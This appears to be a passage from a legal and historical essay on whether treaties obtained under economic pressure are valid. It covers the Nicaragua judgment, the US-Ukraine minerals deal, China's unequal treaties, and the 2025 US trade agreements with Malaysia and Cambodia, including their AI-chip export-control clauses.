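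One can argue around that reading by saying that severe economic pressure is itself a kind of force, that it breaches the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs, or that any threat to do something unlawful, such as breaking a trade commitment, is an improper way to get a treaty.

### Economic pressure as a kind of force

Hersch Lauterpacht, who wrote the first draft of the rule on coerced treaties, thought the distinction between physical force and other coercion was rather flexible. He suggested that a state could physically compel another by cutting off its imports or its access to the sea until it starved. In *Negotiations at Gunpoint*, an article for the website Just Security, Pizzi and Vishchyk (2025) use his remarks to support a broad reading of "force".

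Pizzi and Vishchyk also rely on Article 52, which refers to the Charter's principles in general and not only to its ban on force. Those principles include sovereign equality and non-intervention, which a state can violate without using force. They also cite the conference's declaration against economic coercion, which passed by 102 votes to none with four abstentions. Following the international lawyer Olivier Corten, they conclude that most economic pressure leaves a treaty valid, but that exceptionally grave pressure, with results comparable to those of a military attack, could void it.

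The argument from the wording is weaker than it looks, because the phrase about the Charter's principles in Article 52 specifies which uses of force are unlawful. It does not turn every violation of those principles into force. Lauterpacht's example also gives the view less support than it seems to, since closing off a country's access to the sea usually requires naval force.

The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American actions against Nicaragua poses a worse difficulty. The Court held that funding the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, was an intervention in the country's affairs but not in itself a use of force. If paying for an insurgency is not force, it is hard to see how refusing to buy a country's sugar could be. A defender of the broad reading can answer that the Court was classifying one kind of act, and that an embargo that killed as many people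 as a bombing campaign would deserve the same treatment as the bombing. The moral argument is respectable, but a court would have to go well beyond the Nicaragua judgment to accept it.

### Economic pressure as unlawful intervention

The argument from the duty of non-intervention has a better textual basis. In October 1970, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* stated that no state may use "economic, political or any other type of measures" to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights and to secure advantages from it. The Assembly put this sentence under non-intervention and did not include economic measures in the separate section on force, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the two arguments as one.

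General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states by themselves, but the 1970 resolution describes its principles as "basic principles of international law". The International Court of Justice used it as evidence of a customary rule in the Nicaragua case. The court noted that the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 1965 while calling it "only a statement of political intention", but had made no such statement about the 1970 resolution.

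The Court defined a prohibited intervention as one that uses coercion over matters each state may decide freely, including its economic system and foreign policy. Joining an AI arrangement is a foreign-policy decision, so a state that complained of pressure to join could easily show that the pressure concerned such a matter. Most of the argument would be about whether the means used were coercive.

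The judgment offers little support for this view. The United States had ended economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent, and imposed a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. The Court replied in one sentence, without giving reasons, that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the customary rule. It rejected the argument even though the United States had refused to take part in this phase of the case and was not there to oppose it.

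One can read that sentence narrowly, because the Court referred only to the measures "here complained of" and Nicaragua was not trying to escape a treaty it had signed under pressure. But Nicaragua had alleged that the United States was damaging its economy to make it accept American political demands, and a state coerced into a treaty would make a similar claim. A general embargo is also one of the more severe measures a government can take using trade alone. A state trying to void a treaty on this ground would need either to show much more severe pressure or to find a court willing to reconsider.

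Some of the governments that used to resist rules on economic coercion might now welcome them. *Two Approaches to Economic Coercion* (2024) describes how Western states, which often used economic pressure, long opposed international regulation of it, then turned against such pressure once China began to use its own leverage. In May 2023, G7 leaders complained of a "disturbing rise in incidents of economic coercion". Later that year, EU legislators wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that the General Assembly's 1970 sentence on economic measures reflects customary law and is binding. This supports the wide reading, since customary law develops partly from what states say the law is, but the support would be stronger if the same states said the rule also applied to their own conduct.

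Even a proven intervention would not obviously void the resulting treaty. Article 53 of the Convention voids treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm, but it concerns what a treaty requires, not how a state obtained it. Ding also finds no recognised peremptory norm that an unequal trade agreement clearly violates. Ordinarily, a state that commits an unlawful act must stop and make reparation. The victim could argue that proper reparation means releasing it from the treaty. It might also suspend its own obligations as a countermeasure, a proportionate but otherwise unlawful act that a state may take against a state that has wronged it. That would bring some of the practical benefit of invalidity, but a small state that stopped performing would risk provoking the sanction it had signed the treaty to avoid.

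### Threats to break a legal commitment

The last argument is that a treaty's validity should depend on whether the stronger state could lawfully do what it threatened. In contract law, if a builder threatens to abandon a half-finished house unless the owner pays more than they agreed, English and American courts can sometimes set aside the new price because the builder had no right to walk away. Treaty law already applies this test to threats of force, and the proposal would extend it to threats about trade.

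The Nicaragua judgment supports this argument more than the other two. The Court said that a state need not continue trading with another "longer than it sees fit to do so", unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. The United States had such a treaty with Nicaragua, a 1956 agreement on friendship, commerce and navigation that either side could end with a year's written notice. It gave notice on the day it imposed the embargo, and the Court held that the embargo had broken the treaty.

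The treaty also had an exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The judges refused to let the United States decide for itself what was necessary, and they found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had suddenly become a threat in May 1985. They did not think the sugar cut was severe enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. Ending aid could defeat it only in exceptional circumstances, since a donor gives aid voluntarily. Although the embargo was not an unlawful intervention, it was still unlawful because the United States had promised to keep trading.

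Promises of this kind are common. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agree to limit their tariffs and not to discriminate between trading partners, and World Commerce Review's *Can the World Trade Organization survive?* accuses the United States of disregarding both commitments. If so, American negotiators who offered Malaysia and Cambodia relief from such tariffs were offering to stop or refrain from something the United States had already promised not to do.

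Malaysia or Cambodia could in theory take the matter to the WTO, but the new agreements restrict some WTO challenges. Cambodia, for instance, may not contest American measures that rebate or do not impose direct taxes on exports. Ding doubts that a WTO member can validly sign away its right to bring a case, since the dispute system also protects the other members. A small state that sued would still risk retaliation, and the WTO's appeal body no longer functions.

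Lawyers can apply this test more easily than the others because they can look up what a state has promised. But a tariff one percentage point above the agreed limit is unlawful, while ending food aid during a famine may be lawful, so the test would also need to require that the threat be grave. The Convention does not list unlawful threats in general among the grounds of invalidity, so states would have to develop the test as a new rule.

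### The US-Ukraine minerals agreement

The minerals agreement that Ukraine signed with the United States on 30 April 2025 tests these arguments as well as any recent treaty. The idea came partly from Ukraine. In the autumn of 2024, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy suggested opening the country's minerals to investment by its allies, as part of a plan to strengthen its position against Russia.

On 12 February 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented a document that would have given the United States half of Ukraine's rare earth minerals in return for past aid, and asked Zelenskyy to sign it on the spot. Zelenskyy refused. According to Pizzi and Vishchyk, the United States then proposed a harsher version, under which Ukraine would pay resource revenues into a wholly American-owned fund until the fund held $500 billion. Zelenskyy also refused that version.

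Three sources told Reuters that American negotiators had meanwhile raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army uses for communications and drones. One of them said Ukraine was told on 20 February that it faced an imminent shutoff without a deal, according to Global News' *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine’s Starlink access over minerals* (2025). Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal* noted that Elon Musk, whose company owns Starlink, denied the report two days later. Because the sources were anonymous, a court would want more evidence.

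The pressure over military help is better documented. In early March the United States suspended promised military aid and stopped sharing intelligence. Its envoy, Keith Kellogg, compared this to hitting a mule across the nose with a two-by-four to get its attention. The aim of this pressure is less certain, since the United States was also pressing Ukraine to negotiate peace with Russia. At the end of March the United States added new demands, including repayment of earlier aid with 4 per cent interest before Ukraine could draw profits from a joint fund.

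Roughly two weeks before the signing, Pizzi and Vishchyk argued that a treaty obtained in this way could be void. On the broad reading of force, withdrawing weapons and intelligence from a country fighting for its survival may be as grave as attacking it. They also offered an argument for people who accept only the narrow reading. Russia was using armed force against Ukraine, and Article 52 does not specify who must use the force that procures a treaty. If the United States exploited Russia's invasion to get Ukraine's signature, force had procured the treaty, even though the force was Russia's.

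They support this with a hypothetical in which one state threatens to attack another unless it makes a treaty with a third. Such a treaty probably should be void. But in that case the attacker makes the threat to produce the treaty, whereas Russia did not invade Ukraine to get minerals for the United States. Some commentators reject the extension to third states altogether. The extension would also endanger many agreements that victims of aggression need, since any invaded country that buys weapons on hard terms does so because of the invasion.

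The final agreement was much better for Ukraine than the drafts. UkraineInvest's *Ukraine and the United States sign Economic Partnership Agreement*, which gives the Ukrainian government's account, says that Ukraine keeps ownership of its resources and pays half of the revenue from new licences, but not existing ones, into the fund. The two countries manage the fund as equals, and for the first ten years it reinvests all profits in Ukraine. The United States can count future military aid as part of its contribution, but not past aid. The agreement's text, published in UNITED24 Media's *Full Text of US-Ukraine Critical Minerals Agreement Released* (2025), gives Ukraine no security guarantee. It leaves disputes to "mutual consultation" and stays in force until both parties agree to end it, so Ukraine cannot withdraw on its own.

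The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Agreement* (2025) called the deal with Ukraine "a fully collaborative partnership" from start to finish. But Kılavuz, in *Coercion and Consequences*, still considered the deal's validity "highly questionable" after the signing, because the threat to military aid had brought a reluctant Ukraine back to negotiations.

Nobody with the power to declare the treaty void has done so, probably for several reasons. The agreement does not send disputes to a court. Ukraine's government presented the terms as a success, and parliament ratified them on 8 May, according to Chambers' *Is it a mineral deal* (2025). Claiming coercion would also have antagonised a country whose weapons and intelligence Ukraine still needed. This dependence should worry supporters of the narrow reading too, because the states with the strongest complaints may be the least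 able to raise them.

Ukraine would have had a difficult case even before a willing court, though. It had refused repeated demands and won large concessions, which suggests that it had some freedom to refuse, although a coerced state can still win concessions. The larger problem is that the United States mostly threatened to end its aid, and the Nicaragua judgment suggests that this was lawful unless a binding agreement required the aid. The pressure on Ukraine was extremely grave but may have been lawful. Malaysia and Cambodia faced tariffs that were probably unlawful, but that pressure was much less grave.

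### A refused chip licence

Suppose the United States refuses to license exports of advanced chips to a country unless that country joins a binding AI agreement. No state has a general legal duty to export chips. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) is very critical of American chip controls, but it accepts that states have a recognised right to control what leaves their territory and that international law limits this right only modestly.

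The broad reading of force would rarely help a country refused chips. A lack of new chips may hold back its economy for years, but it does not resemble an armed attack. The comparison would be less far-fetched if the exporter could also disable systems that hospitals or power grids already depended on.

Non-intervention fits the case better, because the exporter would be using its control of chips to dictate another state's foreign policy. The obstacle is again the Court's view that a state may stop trading when it likes. American controls go further, because the US government also claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or machinery. It can therefore stop a manufacturer in Taiwan from selling to a buyer in a third country, whereas Nicaragua could at least look for other customers. A right to end one's own trade does not obviously include a right to stop others from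 trading, and a refused state would do well to base its argument on this difference.

To show that the threat was unlawful, the refused state needs a specific promise. WTO rules cover some export restrictions, but they allow broad exceptions for national security. In a dispute over Russian restrictions on transit, a WTO panel held that a government's use of this exception can be reviewed to some extent. No panel has yet applied the rules to AI chips. A treaty that guaranteed supply would give a buyer a much stronger claim, and even a simple notice clause, like the one in the 1956 treaty with Nicaragua, would make a sudden cut-off unlawful. A government negotiating over chips now should probably ask for a notice clause.

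### Separating coercion from hard bargaining

The main objection to the wide reading is still that no workable line separates coercion from hard bargaining. *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) observes that neither courts nor scholars have developed a definition of coercion, even though the rule on intervention depends on it. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Revisiting Coercion* (2023) quotes Caroline Krass, then the US Defense Department's top lawyer, calling its scope "particularly undertheorized and underdeveloped". Townley reports in *Intervention's Idiosyncrasies* that lawyers tend to portray the rule as either so strict that it forbids common sanctions or so vague that it means nothing.

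A line can be useful without being sharp. Courts decide whether self-defence was proportionate, and many cases are clear even though some are hard. But a proposed line must sort at least the common cases, and some proposals do this better than others.

Milanovic's *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* distinguishes two models. In coercion as extortion, a state demands a concession and harms another state, or threatens to, in order to get it. In coercion as control, a state materially deprives another of its ability to control its own sovereign choices. The extortion model naturally fits a forced treaty, but it also fits much trade diplomacy, so it would be too broad without some threshold of harm.

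EU legislators supplied something like a threshold in the Anti-Coercion Instrument. They define economic coercion as applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the Union or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, "thereby interfering in the legitimate sovereign choices" of either. Officials then have to consider five factors:

- how severe, broad and lasting the measure is, and how much pressure it creates
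- whether the foreign state is engaged in a pattern of interference
- how far it encroaches on an area of sovereignty
- whether it is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised
- whether it first tried seriously, and in good faith, to settle the matter by negotiation or adjudication

A tribunal could sensibly ask these questions about the pressure behind a treaty. But the legislators did not say how to weigh the answers, and they wrote the list for a different purpose. The European Union uses it to decide whether to respond to pressure on itself, so it judges its own case. It can also adjust its response to the seriousness of the offence, whereas a tribunal could not adjust a finding of invalidity in this way.

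The most workable rule would probably combine the tests of gravity and unlawfulness. A state would have to show that the other side threatened to break a legal obligation, that the threatened harm was grave enough to leave no reasonable alternative, and that the threat led it to accept the treaty. The victim could then choose whether to end the treaty, which would be less disruptive than treating it as void from the start. This rule would give negotiators fair warning, but it would help very few states. Ukraine would probably fail to show that the threats were unlawful, Malaysia and Cambodia would struggle to show that they had no reasonable alternative, and a country that had not been promised chips would have no claim.

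## The Chinese tradition of unequal treaties

On both readings of the Vienna Convention, the validity of a treaty made under pressure depends on how the stronger side got the signature. For about a century, Chinese politicians and jurists have also asked what the weaker side had to promise. They usually use the term "unequal treaties" for the agreements that foreign powers made with China between 1842 and the 1940s.

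### The treaties of 1842 to 1844

The First Opium War began after a Qing commissioner destroyed British merchants' opium at Guangzhou in 1839. In August 1842, Qing negotiators signed the Treaty of Nanjing aboard one of the British warships lying off the city. China ceded Hong Kong Island, promised to pay 21 million silver dollars, and opened five treaty ports (Guangzhou, Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai) where British merchants could live and trade under their own consuls. It also gave up the system under which foreigners at Guangzhou could deal only with licensed Chinese merchants. In return, Britain agreed to stop fighting and to withdraw its troops in stages as China paid.

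The Treaty of Nanjing mentioned a "fair and regular" tariff but did not set the rates. In 1843 the two governments fixed most of them at around 5 per cent of the goods' value. Because the rates were part of a treaty, China could not raise them without Britain's agreement, and it did not regain full control of its tariffs until about 1930.

The rules of 1843 also gave British consuls jurisdiction over British subjects accused of crimes in China. A British sailor who killed someone in Shanghai would face a consul applying English law, while Chinese magistrates kept jurisdiction over Chinese suspects. Chinese people in London got no similar privilege. Ding, whose argument about coercive trade agreements draws on this history, lists these privileges among the terms of the 1842 Treaty of Nanjing, but they were not granted until the 1843 rules.

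In October 1843 the Treaty of the Bogue added a most-favoured-nation clause, under which British subjects would automatically receive any new privileges the emperor granted to the subjects of another country. China got no matching right in Britain.

The United States obtained similar terms without a war. Its envoy, Caleb Cushing, arrived with warships and signed the Treaty of Wangxia near Macau in July 1844. The treaty fixed China's tariff on American trade, set out the consuls' jurisdiction in more detail, let Americans build hospitals and churches in the ports, and included its own most-favoured-nation clause. One provision favoured China, under which the United States agreed not to protect Americans who smuggled opium.

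Under these clauses, any concession that one power extracted from China, by war or by negotiation, extended to all the others as well. The Americans had secured a right to revise their treaty after twelve years, and in the 1850s British diplomats used the Bogue clause to claim the same right. The clauses also made it hard for China to reward a friendly power or isolate a hostile one.

### Why Qing officials accepted some of the worst terms

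Qing officials often did not resist the treaty terms that later Chinese nationalists hated most. Foreign jurisdiction, for example, looked convenient to them. Chinese governments had long let foreign merchant communities settle their own disputes, and in 1835 the Qing had allowed the Central Asian state of Kokand to keep an official at Kashgar with authority over its traders. Craven (2005), in *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?*, quotes a maxim attributed to the poet and official Su Dongpo, that one should not rule barbarians "on the same principles as Chinese". An official who believed this would have been glad to let foreign consuls deal with their own nationals.

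The most-favoured-nation clause also fitted an older idea that the emperor treated all foreigners with the same benevolence. It was tactically useful too, because American and French merchants would owe their access to the emperor rather than to the British. The new tariff rates were not obviously lower than the old official ones, and foreign merchants had complained mainly about the irregular fees that local officials added. Few people at court thought of tariffs as a way to protect industry, and China had little modern industry to protect.

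The court cared about land, silver and rank. In 1858, during the next war, Britain demanded the right to keep a minister in Beijing. The Xianfeng emperor was so alarmed that he was prepared to give up all customs duties on foreign trade if the powers dropped this and a few other demands, but his own negotiators talked him out of it. A modern trade minister would find that bargain absurd, since most states now exchange ambassadors routinely and few would surrender their customs revenue.

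A lack of protest at signing is poor evidence that a treaty's terms are fair. Qing officials consented to the tariff and the consular courts in the sense that they understood the words and saw little wrong with them. They did not foresee that the tariff would limit industrial policy for more than eighty years, or that nearly twenty states would run courts on Chinese soil.

### From Grotius to the Common Programme

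European jurists wrote about unequal treaties two centuries before the Treaty of Nanjing. *Equal or Unequal* (Li, 2016) traces the term to Hugo Grotius, who called a treaty equal if it gave both sides equal advantages. Grotius thought a treaty could also be unequal to the disadvantage of the stronger party, for instance if that party promised to help a weaker one and asked for nothing in return. In 1758, Emer de Vattel similarly defined unequal treaties as those in which the allies do not promise each other "the same things, or things equivalent".

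None of this made the treaties invalid. Christian von Wolff held that a treaty was valid if the parties had properly agreed to it, however inequitable its terms. Grotius upheld even unjust treaties that victors had imposed. These writers used "unequal" to classify treaties, much as a lawyer today might distinguish a loan from a gift.

Soviet lawyers and diplomats turned the idea of unequal treaties into a reason for refusing to perform them. In 1919 the new Soviet government offered to renounce the privileges that the tsars had taken in China. Soviet doctrine held that the duty to observe treaties did not extend to "annexationist and enslaving agreements", in the words of the jurist Kozhevnikov, quoted by Craven. The doctrine reached China at a useful time, after the victors at the 1919 Paris peace conference had given Japan the German rights in Shandong that Chinese diplomats had hoped to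 recover.

In the 1920s the phrase *bupingdeng tiaoyue*, "unequal treaties", became a slogan of party politics. The Nationalist Party demanded the abolition of all such treaties in its manifesto of January 1924, and Sun Yat-sen repeated the demand in the testament he signed shortly before he died in March 1925. Two months later police under British command shot demonstrators in Shanghai, and the slogan spread through strikes and boycotts across the country. The government in Beijing preferred to speak of revising the treaties, while the Nationalists and Communists demanded abolition. After the two parties split in 1927, each accused the other of selling out to foreigners.

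When the Communists won the civil war, they took a more cautious position than the slogan suggested. Article 55 of the Common Programme, the provisional constitution of September 1949, required the new government to examine the treaties that the Nationalists had made with foreign states and to "recognise, abrogate, revise, or renegotiate them" according to their contents. The article left the choice of remedy to the government and did not declare any treaty void from the start.

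Jurists in the People's Republic supplied the legal theory. The best known was Wang Tieya of Peking University, who compiled the standard collection of China's old treaties, more than a thousand documents from 1689 to 1949. He argued that unequal treaties violated the sovereign equality of states, a basic principle of international law, and that states were therefore not bound to observe them. That argument goes further than Article 55, and much further than Grotius or Vattel.

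### National humiliation and Chinese agency

In China's official history, the treaties began a "century of humiliation" that the Communist Party ended. The preamble to the constitution dates the country's fall into semi-colonial status from 1840. Schoolbooks and museums describe a corrupt dynasty that gave way to foreign guns and a people who stood up in 1949. But Britain and the United States had already surrendered their consular courts to the Nationalists in 1943.

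Dong Wang's *China's Unequal Treaties* (2005) is a history of the phrase "unequal treaties". Wang shows that rival Chinese parties retold the story of the treaties to unite the country and claim the right to govern it. The phrase was most useful when it was loose, and Wang found no agreement on what it meant or how many treaties it covered. For example, Communists condemned the commercial treaty that the Nationalists signed with the United States in 1946 as unequal, even though most of its clauses gave each country's citizens the same rights in the other. They objected because American companies could use those rights in a ruined China, while very few Chinese companies could use them in America.

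Wang's account means that one cannot cite "the Chinese doctrine of unequal treaties" as if it were a settled rule with a fixed list of cases. It does not imply that the Opium War was a fiction or that the Qing negotiated freely at Nanjing, because a phrase can become popular for political reasons and still describe something real.

Other historians stress how Chinese officials used the treaties. Pär Cassel argues in *Grounds of Judgment* (2012) that consular jurisdiction in China grew partly out of the Qing practice of treating Manchus and Chinese separately under the law. In 1871 China and Japan granted each other consular jurisdiction. By 1882, less than forty years after the Treaty of the Bogue, Qing officials had learned to use it against a weaker neighbour and imposed a one-sided version on Korea.

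This work shows that Qing officials, and not only foreigners, made decisions. But it weakens the charge that the treaties were imposed less than it may seem to. Officials can bargain skilfully over a treaty's details and still be unable to refuse it, as the Qing clearly were in August 1842.

### Imposition and one-sided content

Li distinguishes two complaints that the phrase "unequal treaty" tends to merge. A treaty is procedurally unequal if one party coerced or pressed the other into it, so that the result does not reflect what the weaker party wanted. It is substantively unequal if its rights and duties are unbalanced, which a reader can assess from the text alone. Early writers cared mostly about substance. Attention shifted to procedure in the twentieth century, and Li observes that the Vienna Convention addresses coercion but not one-sided content.

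A treaty can meet either test without meeting the other. Britain imposed the Treaty of Nanjing by force, but one of its clauses is equal in content, since it required British and Chinese officials to write to each other as equals. The American jurist Henry Wheaton, whom Craven quotes, noted with satisfaction in his treatise that China had been compelled "to acknowledge the independence and equality of other nations".

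The Lomé Convention of 1975 placed most of its obligations on the European Community, but nobody had forced the Community to accept them. It let most exports from 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states enter duty-free and did not require those states to open their own markets in return. It is hard to believe that this made the treaty objectionable, so one-sided content alone does not seem to be enough to make a treaty objectionable.

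Japan and Siam accepted low tariffs and consular courts in the 1850s and 1860s. Li treats their treaties as unrelated to war or defeat, which is true only in a narrow sense. Commodore Perry had brought American warships into Edo Bay before Japan signed its first treaty in 1854, and Japanese officials knew what had happened to China. Li's examples do show that the terms could be much the same whether a state had been bombarded or only knew that another had been.

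The first test is whether the weaker state could have refused, and the second is whether it got a fair return. The strongest complaints are about treaties that fail both tests, as most of the terms of the Treaty of Nanjing and the Treaty of the Bogue did.

### Objections and replies

Critics object first that every treaty is unequal in some way. Craven reports that they ask how unequal the parties must be before an agreement loses its force, which kinds of power count and how anyone would measure them, and whether a rule requiring balance would also forbid concessions designed to help poor states. The Swiss jurist Lucius Caflisch, whom Craven quotes, added that an imbalance in one treaty may offset a reverse imbalance in another, so reading a single treaty can mislead. Li similarly observes that states rarely exchange an apple for an apple and more often exchange an apple for a banana.

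This objection has become stronger because scholars have used the label so loosely that it gives a court little guidance. The label covers the Treaty of Nanjing, but Li notes that scholars have also applied it to investment treaties, the WTO, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UN climate convention and even the UN Charter.

A second group of critics thinks the law has already dealt with what was wrong at Nanjing, because colonial rule has ended and Article 52 now voids treaties procured by unlawful force. Craven replies that this is hard to reconcile with the other objection, that inequality is everywhere and cannot be cured, because then the law has not cured it. Craven also argues that treaties have authority because people assume they broadly serve both sides, and that claiming nobody can tell whether they do weakens that assumption too.

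A better argument for the existing law is what the jurist Arnold McNair called "forensic equality". Once a treaty is in force, it binds the small state and the large one equally, and either can hold the other to the text, so the power that shaped the bargain is supposed to stop mattering. This protects the small state where a court has jurisdiction and the text imposes duties on both. The protection is much weaker if nearly all the duties fall on the small state, which then has little to enforce.

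Governments have also used the doctrine selectively. The Soviet Union renounced tsarist privileges in China but kept its stake in the Chinese Eastern Railway. In 1963, after Beijing and Moscow had fallen out, the People's Daily listed Russia's nineteenth-century border treaties among the unequal ones. Jacques deLisle, whom Craven cites, explained the Chinese doctrine as the self-interested position of a newcomer too weak to change the rules. But great powers are just as self-interested when they insist on strict observance of treaties, and E. H. Carr thought this insistence could be "a weapon used by the ruling nations". Selective use is a reason to check each claim carefully, but it does not show that the claims are false.

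Li would allow challenges to the validity of unequal treaties only in very limited and exceptional situations, which seems about right. The content test is too vague to void a treaty by itself. It works better as a reason to re-examine the treaty and ask for different terms, as in Article 55.

### The American agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia

On 26 October 2025, during a summit in Kuala Lumpur, the United States signed separate Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with Cambodia and Malaysia. Both preambles emphasise a "shared commitment to sovereignty" (World Trade Institute, *Cambodia*; The American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025).

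The pressure came from tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025, at 24 per cent for Malaysia and 49 per cent for Cambodia. Cambodia's rate fell to 19 per cent on 31 July, while talks continued. According to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, U.S. to Further Strengthen Bilateral Trade Relations*, the negotiators held seven virtual conferences and three rounds of in-person meetings. Cambodia thus had time to bargain, but a return to 49 per cent would have been disastrous because its economy depends largely on clothing exports.

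Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) warned in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that if Malaysia did not sign the agreement, its exports would face tariffs of 24 per cent or more, possibly "30%, 40%, 50%, or any rate deemed appropriate by the United States". It also feared new duties on semiconductors, of which Malaysia sold 56.2 billion ringgit's worth to the United States in 2024. Two weeks later, the ministry called the agreement a response to unilateral American tariffs, not a conventional trade agreement that Malaysia had initiated (The Vibes, 2025).

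The ministry meant this as a defence, but it is also good evidence for the first test. Malaysia signed because it expected something worse if it did not. The ministry's defence is weaker evidence that Malaysia could not refuse. The difference between 19 and 24 per cent is painful but survivable, and the ministry insisted that it had kept full control over the negotiations. Cambodia's case is stronger because the two outcomes were thirty percentage points apart.

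The second test depends on the clauses. These are the main ones in the Malaysian agreement:

| Subject | What Malaysia accepted | What the United States accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs (Article 1.1) | Lower duties on American goods, on a set schedule | A "revised reciprocal tariff" of 19 per cent, with exemptions |
| Services (2.7) | Automatic extension to the United States of services commitments it makes in trade agreements with others, except within ASEAN | No matching duty |
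| WTO challenges (2.12) | No challenge to the other side's direct-tax relief for exports | The same |
| Digital trade (3.3) | Consultation before any new digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential US interests | No matching duty |
| Import restrictions (5.1) | Measures equivalent to American restrictions on third countries, or an agreed timetable, to address a shared concern | An intention to notify Malaysia |
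| Export controls (5.2) | Alignment with American unilateral controls | Freedom to take Malaysia's cooperation into account |
| Investment (6.1) | Help for about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years | Work to "consider supporting" finance for projects in Malaysia |
| Exit (7.5) | A right to leave on 180 days' notice | The same |

The phrase "The United States shall" occurs three times in the main text, on tariffs, defence trade and considering investment finance. "Malaysia shall" occurs in 22 of the 32 articles. The services clause is the closest parallel to the 1843 Treaty of the Bogue. Both give the stronger party whatever the weaker one later concedes to anyone else, without giving the weaker party the same right.

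Article 5.2 matters most for AI. Malaysia must bring its own rules into line with every unilateral American export control "in force", and it has to stop its companies from undermining those controls. Malaysia has become a major site for data centres, and this obligation covers the resale and diversion of advanced chips. The drafters did not specify whether "in force" means the controls of October 2025 or whatever Washington adopts later. In exchange, the United States "may" consider Malaysia's cooperation when it administers its own export controls, so Malaysia must help enforce the chip rules without any guarantee of easier access to chips.

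Article 5.3, which Malaysian critics called a "poison pill", allows the United States, after consultations, to end the agreement and restore the April 2025 tariff if Malaysia makes a new bilateral trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests. Neither this clause nor the digital trade clause would clearly stop Malaysia from joining WAICO, which is a multilateral organisation and, according to public descriptions, not a trade agreement.

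MITI responded to critics that Article 5.1 applies only to shared concerns, that Malaysia acts under its own laws, and that Article 3.3 gives Washington no veto. The text supports the last two points fairly well and the first partly. The ministry was less candid about export controls. It wrote that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods, but did not mention the duty to align with unilateral American controls. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, the minister who negotiated the agreement, acknowledged before leaving office that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*.

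Cambodia gave more on tariffs. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, records that Cambodia eliminated its tariffs on all American goods while the United States kept 19 per cent on most of Cambodia's. MITI argued that Cambodia had nonetheless received gentler treatment in other respects because it is a least developed country. Ding reports that Cambodia also agreed to act against unfair practices by foreign-owned companies on its territory, though only in ways "consistent with its sovereign interests".

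Both agreements therefore fail the content test on their face. Caflisch's warning applies here, because much of what the two countries received was tariff relief, which does not look like an American obligation. Whether to count that relief as a benefit depends on whether the United States was entitled to impose the tariff. The agreements are also milder than the treaties of the 1840s, since they transfer no territory and create no foreign courts, and Malaysia can leave in six months.

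### Ding's comparison

Ding argued in January 2026 that these agreements revive the unequal treaties in a modern form. Ding bases this partly on the long series of duties that begin "Cambodia shall" or "Malaysia shall". Ding also compares the new agreements with the nineteenth-century loss of tariff autonomy and most-favoured-nation clauses, but does not mention Malaysia's services clause, which would have been the best example.

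The rest of the case concerns why Washington chose these countries, which Ding describes as "connector states", economies that trade heavily with both China and the United States and can give each indirect access to the other's market. Cambodia, for instance, is building the Funan Techo Canal with Chinese investment. Such a state's place in supply chains makes it worth pressing even if its own market is small. This explains the security clauses better than a desire for market access alone would, since those clauses are mostly about third countries.

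The Malaysian agreement limits legal remedies less than Ding's quotation from it suggests. Ding quotes it as providing that neither party shall contest at the WTO "a measure adopted by the other Party", but the full sentence covers only measures that rebate or waive direct taxes on exports, and Article 7.1 preserves the parties' other WTO rights. Cambodia's version is also narrow, but it binds only Cambodia, so Ding's complaint about imbalance holds there.

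Ding looks for forums where the agreements could be contested, but does not conclude that they are void. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on economic coercion in treaties. The request would need the support of a large coalition of states, and the opinion would not be binding. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, could coordinate its members' positions, although its dispute procedures do not cover the United States. Bilateral deals weaken that option because each member that signs alone leaves the others with less bargaining power.

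### What became of the agreements in 2026

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them. Two days later Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, pointed out in The Vibes' *Putrajaya adopts cautious stance after US court overturns Trump tariffs* (2026) that Malaysia had signed its trade agreement with the US but not ratified it. In March he said of the agreement, "It is no longer there, it's null and void," in The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

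Johari argued that the tariff Malaysia had made concessions to reduce no longer existed; he did not allege coercion. The court had ruled on the president's powers, not on the agreement, and RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted that neither government had given formal written notice of termination. Still, the ruling makes the bargaining of 2025 look odd, since Malaysia and Cambodia made concessions to escape tariffs that the president had no power under American law to impose.

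The US administration soon found other legal grounds for tariffs. According to The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026), it imposed a temporary 10 per cent duty on imports and opened new investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair trade practices. When the duty expired on 24 July, the United States put tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies, citing forced labour. Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026) gives Malaysia's rate as 10 per cent.

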